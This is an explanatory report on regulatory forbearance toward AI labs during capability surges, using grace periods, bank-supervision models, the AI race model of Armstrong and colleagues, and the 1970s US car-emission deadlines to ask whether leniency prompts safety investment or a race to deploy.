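# Regulatory forbearance during surges in AI capability and its effect on AI labs

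## What is regulatory forbearance, and why does it appear when AI advances quickly?

Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule that it could enforce, or to enforce it only lightly. Bank supervisors practise it when they let a bank with too little capital stay open. Drug regulators practise it when they give companies an extra year before punishing breaches of a new requirement. Forbearance now matters for AI because governments have begun to pass rules for AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, and the models change faster than officials can learn to supervise them. People disagree about whether labs use the leniency to build up their safety work or to release products before the rules are enforced.

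The political scientist Alisha Holland studied why Latin American politicians tolerate squatters and unlicensed street vendors. *Voting for Forbearance* (Holland, 2015) defines forbearance as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". A forbearing state could punish a violation, chooses not to, and may change its mind. This excludes states with too few inspectors to punish anyone, and states that have legalised the conduct and so given up their right to punish it. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce a law, partly because a government can deliberately understaff an agency to prevent enforcement. *Forbearance* (Holland, 2016) proposes methods for distinguishing the two.

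The fact that leniency can be revoked matters a good deal to a firm deciding how to use it. GARP, an association of risk managers, gives the example of insider trading. Trading records persist, so prosecutors under a later administration can charge people for trades they made years earlier, when nobody seemed to be enforcing the rules.

Some agencies have a formal power to forbear. In 2015 the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, placed broadband companies under a demanding body of law and in the same decision exempted them from many of that law's requirements, as the agency's statute allows. Deacon, in *Administrative Forbearance*, prefers this to quiet non-enforcement because the agency acts openly and courts can review its decision.

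### The forms that leniency takes

A *grace period* is a set time during which a rule either does not yet apply or applies without penalties for breaches. One example comes from the US Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), which Congress passed in 2013 to keep counterfeit medicines out of pharmacies. Its last tracing requirements took effect on 27 November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that it did not intend to enforce them for another year, as Bioprocess Online's *FDA Announces 1-Year "Stabilization" Period For DSCSA Compliance* explains. The FDA's *DSCSA compliance policies establish 1-year stabilization period for implementing electronic systems* says that immediate enforcement might have disrupted the supply of medicines.

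With a *postponed start date*, lawmakers delay the rule itself, usually after firms have planned around the original date. In April 2020 the EU moved the start of its Medical Device Regulation from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. A manufacturer that followed the old rules during that extra year was acting legally, whereas a wholesaler without a tracing system during the FDA's extra year was breaking the law but would not be penalized.

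A *cutoff exemption*, which lawyers also call grandfathering, exempts products already on the market by a given date from a new rule. When Congress introduced premarket review for medical devices in 1976, devices on sale before 28 May of that year could stay on sale without review, some of them for decades.

A *cure period* is time a firm gets to fix a breach after notice, with no penalty if it does. California's 2018 privacy law originally gave businesses 30 days. Regulators can achieve nearly the same result without a statute. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed the regulator's guidance will only have to correct a failure going forward.

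Finally, a rule can be in force but poorly enforced. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit, publish it and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement over the two years to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

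By Holland's test, that looks more like weakness than forbearance. The US consumer finance bureau came closer to forbearance with its rule on small-business loan data, which Regulatory Report (2025) lists among the rules the bureau would not prioritize enforcing. A firm sees no penalty in either case, but weak enforcement ends when the agency hires people or improves its methods, whereas deliberate leniency can end with an election.

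Lawmakers create cutoff exemptions and postponed start dates, and a firm that relies on them breaks no rule. They still count as forbearance here because, like the other forms, they let a firm engage in the conduct the rule targets without legal penalty, for a time or for some products.

### Four dates, four chances to respond

Four dates matter to the firms under any rule: when lawmakers adopt it, when it starts to apply, when a regulator could first penalise a breach, and when a regulator first does. People often treat these as one date, "when the law came in", which hides most of what firms do.

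Adoption fixes a rule's text, so a firm can start hiring and designing systems to comply, or lobbying for a delay. The duties become binding on the date of application. If products launched before that date are exempt, the firm also has a reason to launch just before it. Once the regulator can impose penalties, a breach has an expected cost above zero. Until it imposes the first one, other firms can only guess how large fines will be and what evidence the regulator looks for.

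In the drug-tracing case, ten years passed between adoption and application, and another year before the first possible penalty. Distributors were preparing during this time. Pink Sheet's *As Supply Chain Partners Ramp Up For November DSCSA Deadline* cites a poll in which companies were making significant progress towards the November 2023 date when the FDA gave them longer. That is weaker evidence of goodwill than it seems, because until the announcement the companies had good reason to expect application and enforcement to begin on the same day. They had seen a reprieve in December 2014, though, so some may have suspected another was coming. The agency evidently worried about this, because it warned that the extra year did not justify delay, according to RAPS's *FDA gives firms one year reprieve from DSCSA*.

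It is easier to tell whether a firm responded to the start of its legal duties or to the start of enforcement when the two dates are far apart. The EU's AI Act separates them by design. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that for a year from 2 August 2025, providers of the most advanced models had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them.

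### Why regulators hold back during a surge

A capability surge, such as the one in late 2026, is a period in which AI abilities improve too fast for rules, technical standards or regulators' staff to keep up. From August to October the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or by 3 times, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

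Regulators set grace periods in calendar time. If METR's central estimate is right, a one-year grace period now covers roughly as much progress at Anthropic as two years did before. The models on sale when fines begin may therefore differ a great deal from the ones legislators had in mind.

Officials give labs more room when AI advances quickly partly because they know much less than the labs do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The public figures were also less alarming than the private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic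 put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An official who tested only released models might have seen no acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the change of pace is clear only when the data include unreleased internal models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the public models are becoming harder to measure. A regulator with such limited evidence has reason to fear punishing the wrong thing.

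Unfinished standards make that fear worse, because it is hard to fine a lab for inadequate testing when nobody has settled what adequate testing is. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine American and international texts on advanced AI in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found broad agreement that labs should publish a safety framework, a document on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. The texts differ on which companies and models to cover, what counts as a catastrophe, and whether to require outside testing. Legislators in both California and New York put an outside testing requirement into a bill and removed it before the final version.

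A shortage of staff can also contribute to forbearance. *Bank Capital Forbearance*, a theoretical model of supervisors and undercapitalised banks, traces leniency to a commitment problem in which the supervisor wants banks to believe it will intervene, but intervening is costly when the time comes. Limited capacity makes this problem worse, and banks that doubt the supervisor have less incentive to comply. When capacity is short, each bank also has less reason to raise capital if the others do not. AI labs differ from banks in that no regulator has to recapitalise them, but a small office overseeing several labs that are all releasing models quickly could plausibly face a similar problem.

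Governments also fear losing ground to rivals. CSIS describes an American administration determined to win an AI race, particularly against China, and to remove rules that might slow its companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. On that basis, a regulator in the leading country could hold its labs' best models at their current level for roughly twelve months before the rival caught up, which is a short time but longer than people who invoke the race usually imply.

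*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the premise that regulation means sacrifice. One of its examples is American drug review, where the median time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 while the number of approvals rose. Drug companies had begun to pay fees that funded more reviewers, so the example seems mainly to support the narrower claim that a well-staffed regulator can be both strict and quick. For AI, this is as relevant to the shortage of regulatory staff as it is to the AI race.

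A surge in capability can also push governments toward tighter control. After Anthropic's restricted release in April 2026 of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities unaided, the White House briefly considered reviewing the most capable systems before release. Its June order set up only a voluntary scheme, which left safety testing to the labs' consent, but that same month the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

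### Two hypotheses about what leniency buys

On one view, leniency encourages *good-faith investment*, meaning safety or compliance work that a lab does before it can be penalized for not doing it and continues once penalties apply. The lab has time to build tests that work instead of producing paperwork just to meet a deadline, and it can discuss weaknesses with the regulator without giving it evidence for a fine.

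On the other view, leniency leads to a *race to deploy*, in which a lab brings a release forward, sometimes by cutting safety work, because of rivals or an upcoming rule. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) identifies this risk in rules that tighten only once a model reaches a capability milestone, since labs may hurry past the milestone or conceal how close they are.

Both views make predictions about conduct that outsiders could, in principle, observe.

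| Conduct | Sign of good-faith investment | Sign of a race to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Staff and computing power for safety grow before fines are possible, and stay up | Safety's share shrinks as releases speed up |
| Testing time | The lab delays a launch to finish its tests | Tests get shorter as a rival's launch or a legal date approaches |
| Documentation | Test reports come out by launch, with enough detail to check | Reports come late, thin or not at all |
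| Release dates | Launches follow the state of the tests | Launches bunch just before a cutoff |
| Incidents | The lab reports failures unprompted and fixes the cause | Outsiders find the failures, and they recur |

None of these measures is easy to interpret. Safety spending would be the most informative, but it is the hardest to observe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Documentation is the easiest to observe, but also the easiest to produce for show. Testing time can fall simply because the tools have improved. Incident counts will probably rise wherever a law requires reporting, as New York's RAISE Act does with a 72-hour limit, even if the models become no more dangerous.

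Leniency may also have no effect on what labs do. A lab that spends heavily on safety during a grace period may do so because its customers insist on it, and a lab that launches a model in the last week before a cutoff may have launched then because the model was ready. More convincing evidence therefore comes from comparing the same lab's conduct before and after a penalty becomes possible, or comparing labs that face the same date but have different amounts to lose.

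Both hypotheses can be true, each for different firms. A lab that sells to hospitals and banks may welcome a year to get its testing right, while a competitor with less money and an older model may see the same year as its last chance to launch cheaply. Both can also be true of a single lab, which may hire more testers and move up its release date in the same month.

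## When does leniency make it profitable to invest in safety, and when to race?

How a firm responds to leniency depends on what each of its options costs, and different forms of leniency change those costs differently. A small example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a firm has a product ready to sell, and a rule requires it to run a safety programme costing 30. If the firm finishes the programme before launch, it also loses 30 in sales from the delay. If it launches without the programme, the regulator has a 0.4 chance of catching it and will then fine it 200, so the expected fine is 0.4 × 200 = 80. Running the programme after an illegal launch does not cancel the fine. The firm cares only about money, so it ignores harm to the public unless it has to pay for it.

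### One firm under five regimes

The firm has three options. The table gives the cost of each, and the firm picks the cheapest.

| Regime | Programme, then launch | Launch, then programme | Launch, no programme | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate enforcement | 60 | 110 | 80 | Programme, then launch |
| Grace period with a certain end, no exemption | 60 | 30 | 80 | Launch, then programme |
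| Grace period whose deadline has a 0.3 chance of holding | 60 | 30 | 24 | Launch, no programme |
| Cutoff exemption for products already on sale | 60 | 30 | 0 | Launch, no programme |
| No fine, but customers, insurers or courts would cost an unsafe firm 35 | 60 | 30 | 35 | Launch, then programme |

Under immediate enforcement the firm complies before launch, because complying costs 60 and the expected fine is 80. If its chance of getting caught fell below 0.3, the expected fine would be less than 60 and the firm would stop complying.

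If the deadline is certain and there is no exemption, the firm sells at once and completes the safety programme by then, at a cost of 30. It has no reason to start early, and meanwhile the public uses a product that hasn't had the safety work, and the firm doesn't pay for the harm. Avoiding the delay was worth 30 to the firm, so over a twelve-month grace period the harm outweighs that gain if it averages more than 2.5 a month, leaving aside what customers gain from having the product sooner. A capability surge probably raises the monthly harm, because the products launched during the year are more powerful, but it may also raise customers' gains.

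The example also gives a good argument for grace periods. Suppose the regulator is short of staff and has only a 0.2 chance of catching the firm, which makes the expected fine 40. Under immediate enforcement, the firm would rather face that expected fine than spend 60 on complying. A grace period cuts the cost of complying to 30, so the firm complies. For any chance of getting caught between 0.15 and 0.3, a grace period with a deadline that is certain to hold gets the firm to do safety work it would skip under immediate enforcement.

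This only works if the firm believes in the deadline. In the third row it gives the deadline a 0.3 chance of holding, so the expected fine is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and it does not invest. It would invest if that chance were above 30/80, or 0.375. For the understaffed regulator the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75, so the regulator with the most to gain from a grace period also needs the most believable deadline. The firm has to decide before it learns whether the deadline will hold, because the programme takes too long to put off until then.

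A cutoff exemption removes the reason to invest altogether. Compared with an ordinary grace period, it saves the firm the 30 it would have spent on the programme, so launching before the cutoff date is worth up to 30 to the firm, whether it does so by paying overtime or skipping tests. If a late product would also have to wait for the programme, launching early is worth up to 60. The effect can last for years. Hart (2018) notes in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation* that a chemical company with an exempt product has little reason to develop a safer one that would fall under the new rule. Labs replace their models much faster than chemical companies replace their products, so an exemption should be less valuable to them, unless the law treats an updated model as the old one.

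In the last row no regulator can fine the firm, but it invests anyway because the outside penalty of 35 is more than 30. It still launches before finishing the programme, and a larger penalty would not change that, because the penalty falls only on a firm that never runs the programme. The firm would finish the programme before launch if customers refused to buy until then, or if outsiders also penalised it by more than 30 for the time it spent selling an unsafe product. Outside pressure can also lead a firm to invest when it doubts that a regulator will enforce a deadline. The firm that expected a fine of 24 would invest if customers or courts threatened it with a further 7.

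Real labs are more complicated than this firm. A lab releases several models a year and can spread the cost of one testing team over all of them, so investing is more attractive than the example suggests, although the delay recurs with each launch. Some of the people who run labs also care about safety for its own sake, which affects the calculation in the same way as the 35. The example also assumes that the firm knows what the programme must include. While standards are unfinished, a lab could spend its 30 and then find that the regulator requires something different, so even a conscientious lab has some reason to wait.

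### Rivals and the cost of waiting

The firm in the example complies before launch as long as the delay costs it less than 50. A competitor could easily push the cost above that by taking the firm's customers while it waits, and then even immediate enforcement wouldn't make the firm comply before launch. Most of the extra cost disappears if the regulator delays both firms equally.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1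 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would do so because a small chance of success is worth more to it than none. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3. The runner-up could then overtake only with a safety level below zero, which is impossible, so the leader wins and has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a team with a long lead or friendly rivals can be careful and still win.

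The paper's formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

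In the model, teams are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is. When everyone knows, even a very capable leader cuts corners on safety if a rival is close behind. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to full ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would work. Labs now publish benchmark scores and can make a fair guess at how many months separate them from their rivals, which puts them closer to the full-information case. This suggests that rules requiring labs to disclose their progress could make them less safe. But such rules can also reveal how carefully rivals are testing, which the model leaves out, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

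The model has no regulator, but one is easy to add. If the regulator sets a minimum safety level above what any team would have chosen, every team ends up at that same level. All the scores fall, but the most capable team still wins, and it wins more safely. Forbearance removes that minimum, so a lab that keeps obeying the unenforced rule out of conscience falls behind labs that do not.

The model's assumption of a single finish line fits labs least well. Several labs sell competing AI systems, and one that falls behind may be ahead again within months, so losing any one round matters much less than the model implies. That could change if AI's help with research, which METR thinks is already speeding up Anthropic, gives the leading lab an advantage that others cannot make up. Labs that believed this, even wrongly, would behave more like the teams in the model. The model also assumes that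 each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, whereas some safety work, such as getting an AI to follow instructions reliably, helps sell the product.

### When should a regulator hold back?

In the models so far, the regulator is only a chance of a fine, but economists who study banks have built models in which the regulator makes its own choices.

*Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2005) compares closing troubled banks at once with letting them stay open. In its model, banks lend depositors' money to entrepreneurs for long projects that are worth finishing. An entrepreneur can walk off with the project at any time and loses only the collateral, such as a house. If house prices collapse, the project is as useful as before, but the collateral no longer deters the entrepreneur from taking it, and depositors may want to stop the project and recover what they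 can. Taxpayers can prevent this waste by insuring the depositors. They will agree to this in advance only if the premiums they collect in good times cover their losses in bad ones.

Suppose, for example, that a collapse costs taxpayers 20 and that they can collect at most 5 otherwise. They break even if the probability of a collapse is 0.2, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20. If the probability is lower, taxpayers can insure depositors fully, and the regulator should let every project continue. If it is higher, they can't insure depositors fully, and the regulator has to shut some projects down, in some cases as soon as it is certain that taxpayers will lose money. The regulator's right response to the same crash therefore depends on how likely the crash seemed beforehand.

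By this reasoning, the pandemic was a better excuse for delaying the EU's medical device rules than a capability surge is for going easy on labs, since legislators wrote AI rules partly because they expected rapid progress. However, the analogy between a capability surge and the model's fall in house prices is loose. House prices in the model fall for reasons unrelated to the borrowers, whereas labs cause the surge themselves. A fall in house prices also doesn't change the project's value to society, while a surge can make the product itself more dangerous. And labs pay the public no premium for leniency. All three differences seem to weaken the case for forbearance.

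Strictness can backfire if people anticipate it. In Schilling (2017), *Optimal Forbearance of Bank Resolution*, a regulator announces how many withdrawals it will tolerate before it seizes a bank, and depositors with only partial insurance decide whether to leave their money in. A very patient regulator lets the bank sell most of its assets before it steps in, which leaves little for the depositors who stayed. A very strict one saves more of the assets but then sells them cheaply or manages them worse than the bank did, so depositors rush to withdraw before it acts. The risk of a run is high at both extremes and lowest somewhere in between. A very strict policy can even leave the bank less stable than a promise never to intervene.

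Labs have no depositors who could withdraw their money, but a lab could pre-empt its regulator in other ways, for instance by releasing a model before running a test that might trigger a ban. It is hard to judge how far the result applies to AI, because Schilling assumes that the regulator always keeps its word and that the bank makes no strategic choices, whereas with AI the lab's choices are the main concern.

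A regulator that waits can also learn more about a technology's risks. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), models a technology that raises productivity across many sectors but may cause harm that society discovers only over time. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more could be lost while people are still learning about the risks. Firms that do not bear all of the damage adopt it at the wrong pace. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally does not fully correct this.

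This is close to the opposite of forbearance during a surge, which lets firms spread a technology fastest when people know least about it. The conclusion depends on regulators learning something in the meantime. If labs redact the most informative evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's evidence, the public will learn less from slower adoption. The economist Gans prefers making firms liable after harm occurs, and finds that this works better than restricting them beforehand in many scenarios. In the five-regime example, that amounts to replacing the fine with the 35 from the last row. Liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst accidents, though, because a court cannot collect more than a lab is worth.

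### Threats that nobody believes

A regulator may know the best policy and still be unable to convince firms that it will carry it out. In *Bank capital forbearance and serial gambling*, Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2020) build on their earlier *Bank Capital Forbearance* and use the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s as one historical example. In both papers, a supervisor asks weak banks to raise capital. A bank that agrees pays the cost of raising it. If the bank refuses and the supervisor intervenes, the owners bear the same cost and also lose control of the bank. If it refuses and the supervisor does nothing, they pay nothing. If raising capital costs 30 and an intervention costs 80 in total, a bank, like the firm facing a doubtful deadline, complies only if it thinks the chance of intervention is above 0.375.

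Here a bank's chance of facing intervention depends on what other banks do, so the same rule and supervisor can lead all the banks to comply or all of them to refuse. Suppose there are ten banks and the supervisor can deal with three at a time. If nine comply, the tenth is sure to face intervention if it refuses, so it complies too. If all ten refuse, each faces a 0.3 chance of intervention and an expected cost of 24, so none has reason to switch.

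A supervisor that finds it harder to intervene, perhaps for political reasons, ends up intervening in more banks, because fewer comply voluntarily, and still leaves more banks weak than a credible supervisor would. So a long list of penalties is poor evidence that an AI regulator is effective. The 2020 paper adds that banks may choose similar risks so that they get into trouble at the same time and the supervisor cannot deal with them all. Labs could reach a similar position without planning it. If every lab skips the same expensive test, a regulator will find it hard to say that any lab fell below the industry standard.

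Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, describes how a firm can weaken a deadline by not preparing for it. The firm can comply cheaply by starting years ahead or expensively at the last minute. If it arrives unprepared, enforcing the standard wastes so much money that a government concerned with overall welfare does better to relax it. The firm can predict this, and if it is certain of relief, it does no early work. Where last-minute work costs twice as much as early work, Kleit's formula implies that a firm that puts the chance of relief at 0.7 does about 56 percent of the ideal amount of early work. At 0.9, it does 25 percent. The firm in the five-regime example did nothing at 0.7 because it could not buy part of a programme. Labs can buy part of one, so a doubtful deadline seems more likely to reduce their safety work than to stop it.

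Kleit offers a reason why governments sometimes hold firm. Firms do not know whether the president can overrule an agency that wants to enforce a standard. Granting relief once shows that the president can and will, and after that nobody prepares to comply. A president who thinks ahead may therefore let a wasteful standard stand. However, firms sometimes keep preparing after one reprieve. American drug distributors got one in 2014 and were still preparing for their 2023 deadline.

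### The 1970 car emission standards

At the end of 1970 Congress required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90 percent for the 1975 model year, and to make a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for the 1976 model year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 standards for one year if, among other conditions, the companies had made "all good faith efforts" and the technology was still not available.

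Volvo, International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors applied for the extra year in spring 1972. Manufacturers and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars. Only one had met the standards, and none had met them over the required 50,000 miles. The EPA projected that the companies could meet the standards in time and refused the extra year. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that the agency could later correct a mistaken refusal by relaxing the standards, but probably could not reverse a mistaken decision to suspend them.

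In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit disagreed and sent the decision back. The judges thought the EPA's power to halt car production "would undoubtedly never be exercised", since about one in seven American jobs depended on cars. They also worried that relaxing the standard at the last minute would put a company that had prepared to meet it at a disadvantage. Ford appeared to be ahead of General Motors. If one of the big three could not comply, the government would probably lower the standard to what the slowest company could manage, and Ford would already have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that drove less well.

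The EPA granted the extra year in April 1973 but set interim limits. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) lists these as 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, compared with 0.41 and 3.4 in the original standards. The agency set limits strict enough to require catalytic converters in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so that every manufacturer would gain experience making them. Congress postponed the standards again in 1974, according to *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*, and the EPA gave carmakers another year for their 1977 models, as TIME reported. The final hydrocarbon standard was delayed until 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide standards until 1981, and Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide standard, as Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007) recount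 in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

Still, the pressure led to converters on 1975 models, and the reduction under the interim standards was 83 percent of the final goal, according to an article in the Congressional Record. This looks more like Kleit's partial preparation than like the firm that does nothing once its doubts pass a threshold.

It is less clear that the carmakers held back together. The Justice Department sued the four largest in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls. The settlement barred them from sharing research on those controls, which left an "information vacuum", according to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*. The companies also behaved differently from one another. *Regulator credibility* quotes a summary of Gerard and Lave (2005), *Implementing technology-forcing policies*, in which General Motors and Ford invested heavily while Chrysler may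 have held back because it did not expect regulators to enforce the law.

In earlier work, Gerard and Lave compared the EPA with the car safety agency, which was trying to introduce airbags at the same time. They argued that carmakers found it harder to fight the EPA because it needed an act of Congress to change its deadlines, while the safety agency could change its own. Lee and colleagues object that this overlooks the technology itself, since airbags and catalytic converters may not have been equally hard to develop. The objection is fair, and comparing two agencies cannot settle it. A rule's feasibility also affects its credibility. Hart recounts that California had to scale back its 1990 rule on zero-emission cars because manufacturers could not build them at a reasonable price.

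Firms may also hide what they can do. Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, studied the ratchet effect, in which a company that performs well shows the regulator that it could meet a stricter standard and is then held to one. A lab that develops an expensive test may likewise worry that the next rules will require it. Firms may instead innovate to influence the standard, as in Puller's model, and a lab whose test is better than its rivals' might want the regulator to require it of everyone.

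Like the EPA, AI regulators face a few large companies that know more than the regulators do about what is feasible, and whose products a government would be reluctant to take off the market. But the EPA could measure emissions in grams per mile, and no comparable unit exists for the safety of an AI model. An AI regulator can therefore be lenient by accepting weak tests as sufficient, as well as by postponing deadlines. Fines should be a more credible threat than a shutdown, particularly if they start small and rise.

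### What the models predict for labs

If labs behave even roughly like the firms in these models, five things should follow.

1. Ahead of a believable deadline with no exemption, labs will keep releasing models and will do much of the required safety work in the last months of the grace period.
2. After a postponement, labs will do less work ahead of the next deadline, especially the labs that are furthest behind. Steady safety spending through a postponement would count against this.
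3. Where existing models are exempt, releases will cluster just before the cutoff, unless labs expect to replace those models soon anyway.
4. Labs whose customers, insurers or courts can punish unsafe products will invest before any regulator can fine them, but mostly to prevent failures that those outsiders are able to detect.
5. Labs will test for less time when a rival is close behind and for longer when they are well ahead. The difference will shrink if a regulator holds every lab to the same minimum.

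## Do supervised firms take more risk when oversight slackens?

The best evidence on how firms respond to leniency comes from banking. Banks report their loans to regulators several times a year, so researchers can compare a bank's lending before and after supervision weakened. Occasionally supervision has weakened for some banks but not for similar ones elsewhere, which comes close to an experiment. In most of these cases the banks took more risk. It is less clear that AI labs would do the same, because many of the banks were close to bankruptcy and gambling with insured deposits.

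### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. In the early 1980s, thrifts across the industry lost money because the interest they paid savers rose above the interest they earned on old mortgages. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.3 percent in May 1981. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, reports that by 1982 many thrifts had unrecognised losses larger than their capital, and that the industry's total unrecognised losses exceeded the entire resources of the FSLIC, the federal fund that insured thrift deposits.

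Regulators responded by requiring less capital, which is the owners' own money and the first to absorb losses. The minimum fell from about 5 percent of a thrift's assets to 4 percent in November 1980 and 3 percent in January 1982. Regulators also relaxed the accounting. The insurance fund gave weak thrifts promissory notes in a swap that counted toward their capital, and thrifts could spread some losses over 40 years while booking some gains within five. After 1987 regulators largely ignored the capital standards. According to Hundtofte (2017), *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, new thrifts had 20 years to reach the minimum, so someone could open one with capital of 0.15 percent of assets. Congress meanwhile raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 and let thrifts make riskier loans, including for construction.

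The regulators had few alternatives. Closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost between $25 billion and $100 billion, and the insurance fund had about $6 billion and 34 employees. Neither the president nor Congress was willing to provide more, so the regulators waited for interest rates to fall. Rates fell after 1982, but this helped thrifts less than the rise had hurt them, because homeowners could refinance at the lower rate.

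While the regulators waited, insolvent thrifts had a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 100 and has assets worth 95. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund loses 5. If it stays open, it can invest everything in property projects with an even chance of ending up worth 115 or 55. The owners then get 15 half the time and nothing otherwise, so their expected gain is 7.5. The insurance fund loses 45 half the time, so its expected loss rises from 5 to 22.5. Depositors have no reason to object, because the fund will repay them either way.

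Thrifts' assets grew by 18.6 percent in 1983 and 19.9 percent in 1984, and the thrifts that later failed more than doubled in size between 1982 and 1985. Interest rates had caused the industry's original problems, but by 1987 nearly all of the remaining ones came from bad loans and investments, particularly in Southwestern property. Fraud got most of the press coverage but accounted for only about a tenth of the cost. Healthier thrifts suffered too, because desperate competitors offered savers unsustainably high rates. In 1987 solvent thrifts in Texas had to pay half a percentage point more for deposits than thrifts elsewhere.

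Thomson puts the total cost of the thrift failures at around $200 billion in 1990 dollars. Philip Bartholomew, an economist who studied 1,130 thrifts that regulators had closed or were about to close, attributed $66 billion to delays in closing them. That is about a third of the total, so taxpayers would probably have faced a large bill even if regulators had acted promptly.

In a separate study, Thomson and Ramon DeGennaro followed 952 thrifts that fell short of the capital standards at the end of 1979 and that regulators neither closed nor merged in 1980. By July 1992 regulators had closed 362 of them, at more than twice the projected cost of dealing with all 952 in 1980. The comparison is a little unfair to the regulators, since interest rates had not yet peaked in 1980 and nobody could have known how cheap early closure would prove. George Benston and Mike Carhill concluded that forbearance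 was not particularly costly, but most other analyses contradict that conclusion.

Forbearance did help some insolvent thrifts, which used the extra time to recover once interest rates fell. The 590 that regulators had not closed by 1992 include survivors as well as thrifts that had merged or were awaiting closure. Forbearance also kept mortgages available in towns with few other lenders. But regulators gave the same relief to thrifts that could not recover, and those had a stronger motive to grow than the ones that could.

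### The office that moved to Dallas

The national figures cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from weak supervision, because thrifts were also losing money and gaining new lending powers. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) separates supervision from these other causes by studying the move of one supervisor's office. Twelve regional banks supervised the country's thrifts. In September 1983, the one responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas had better transport links.

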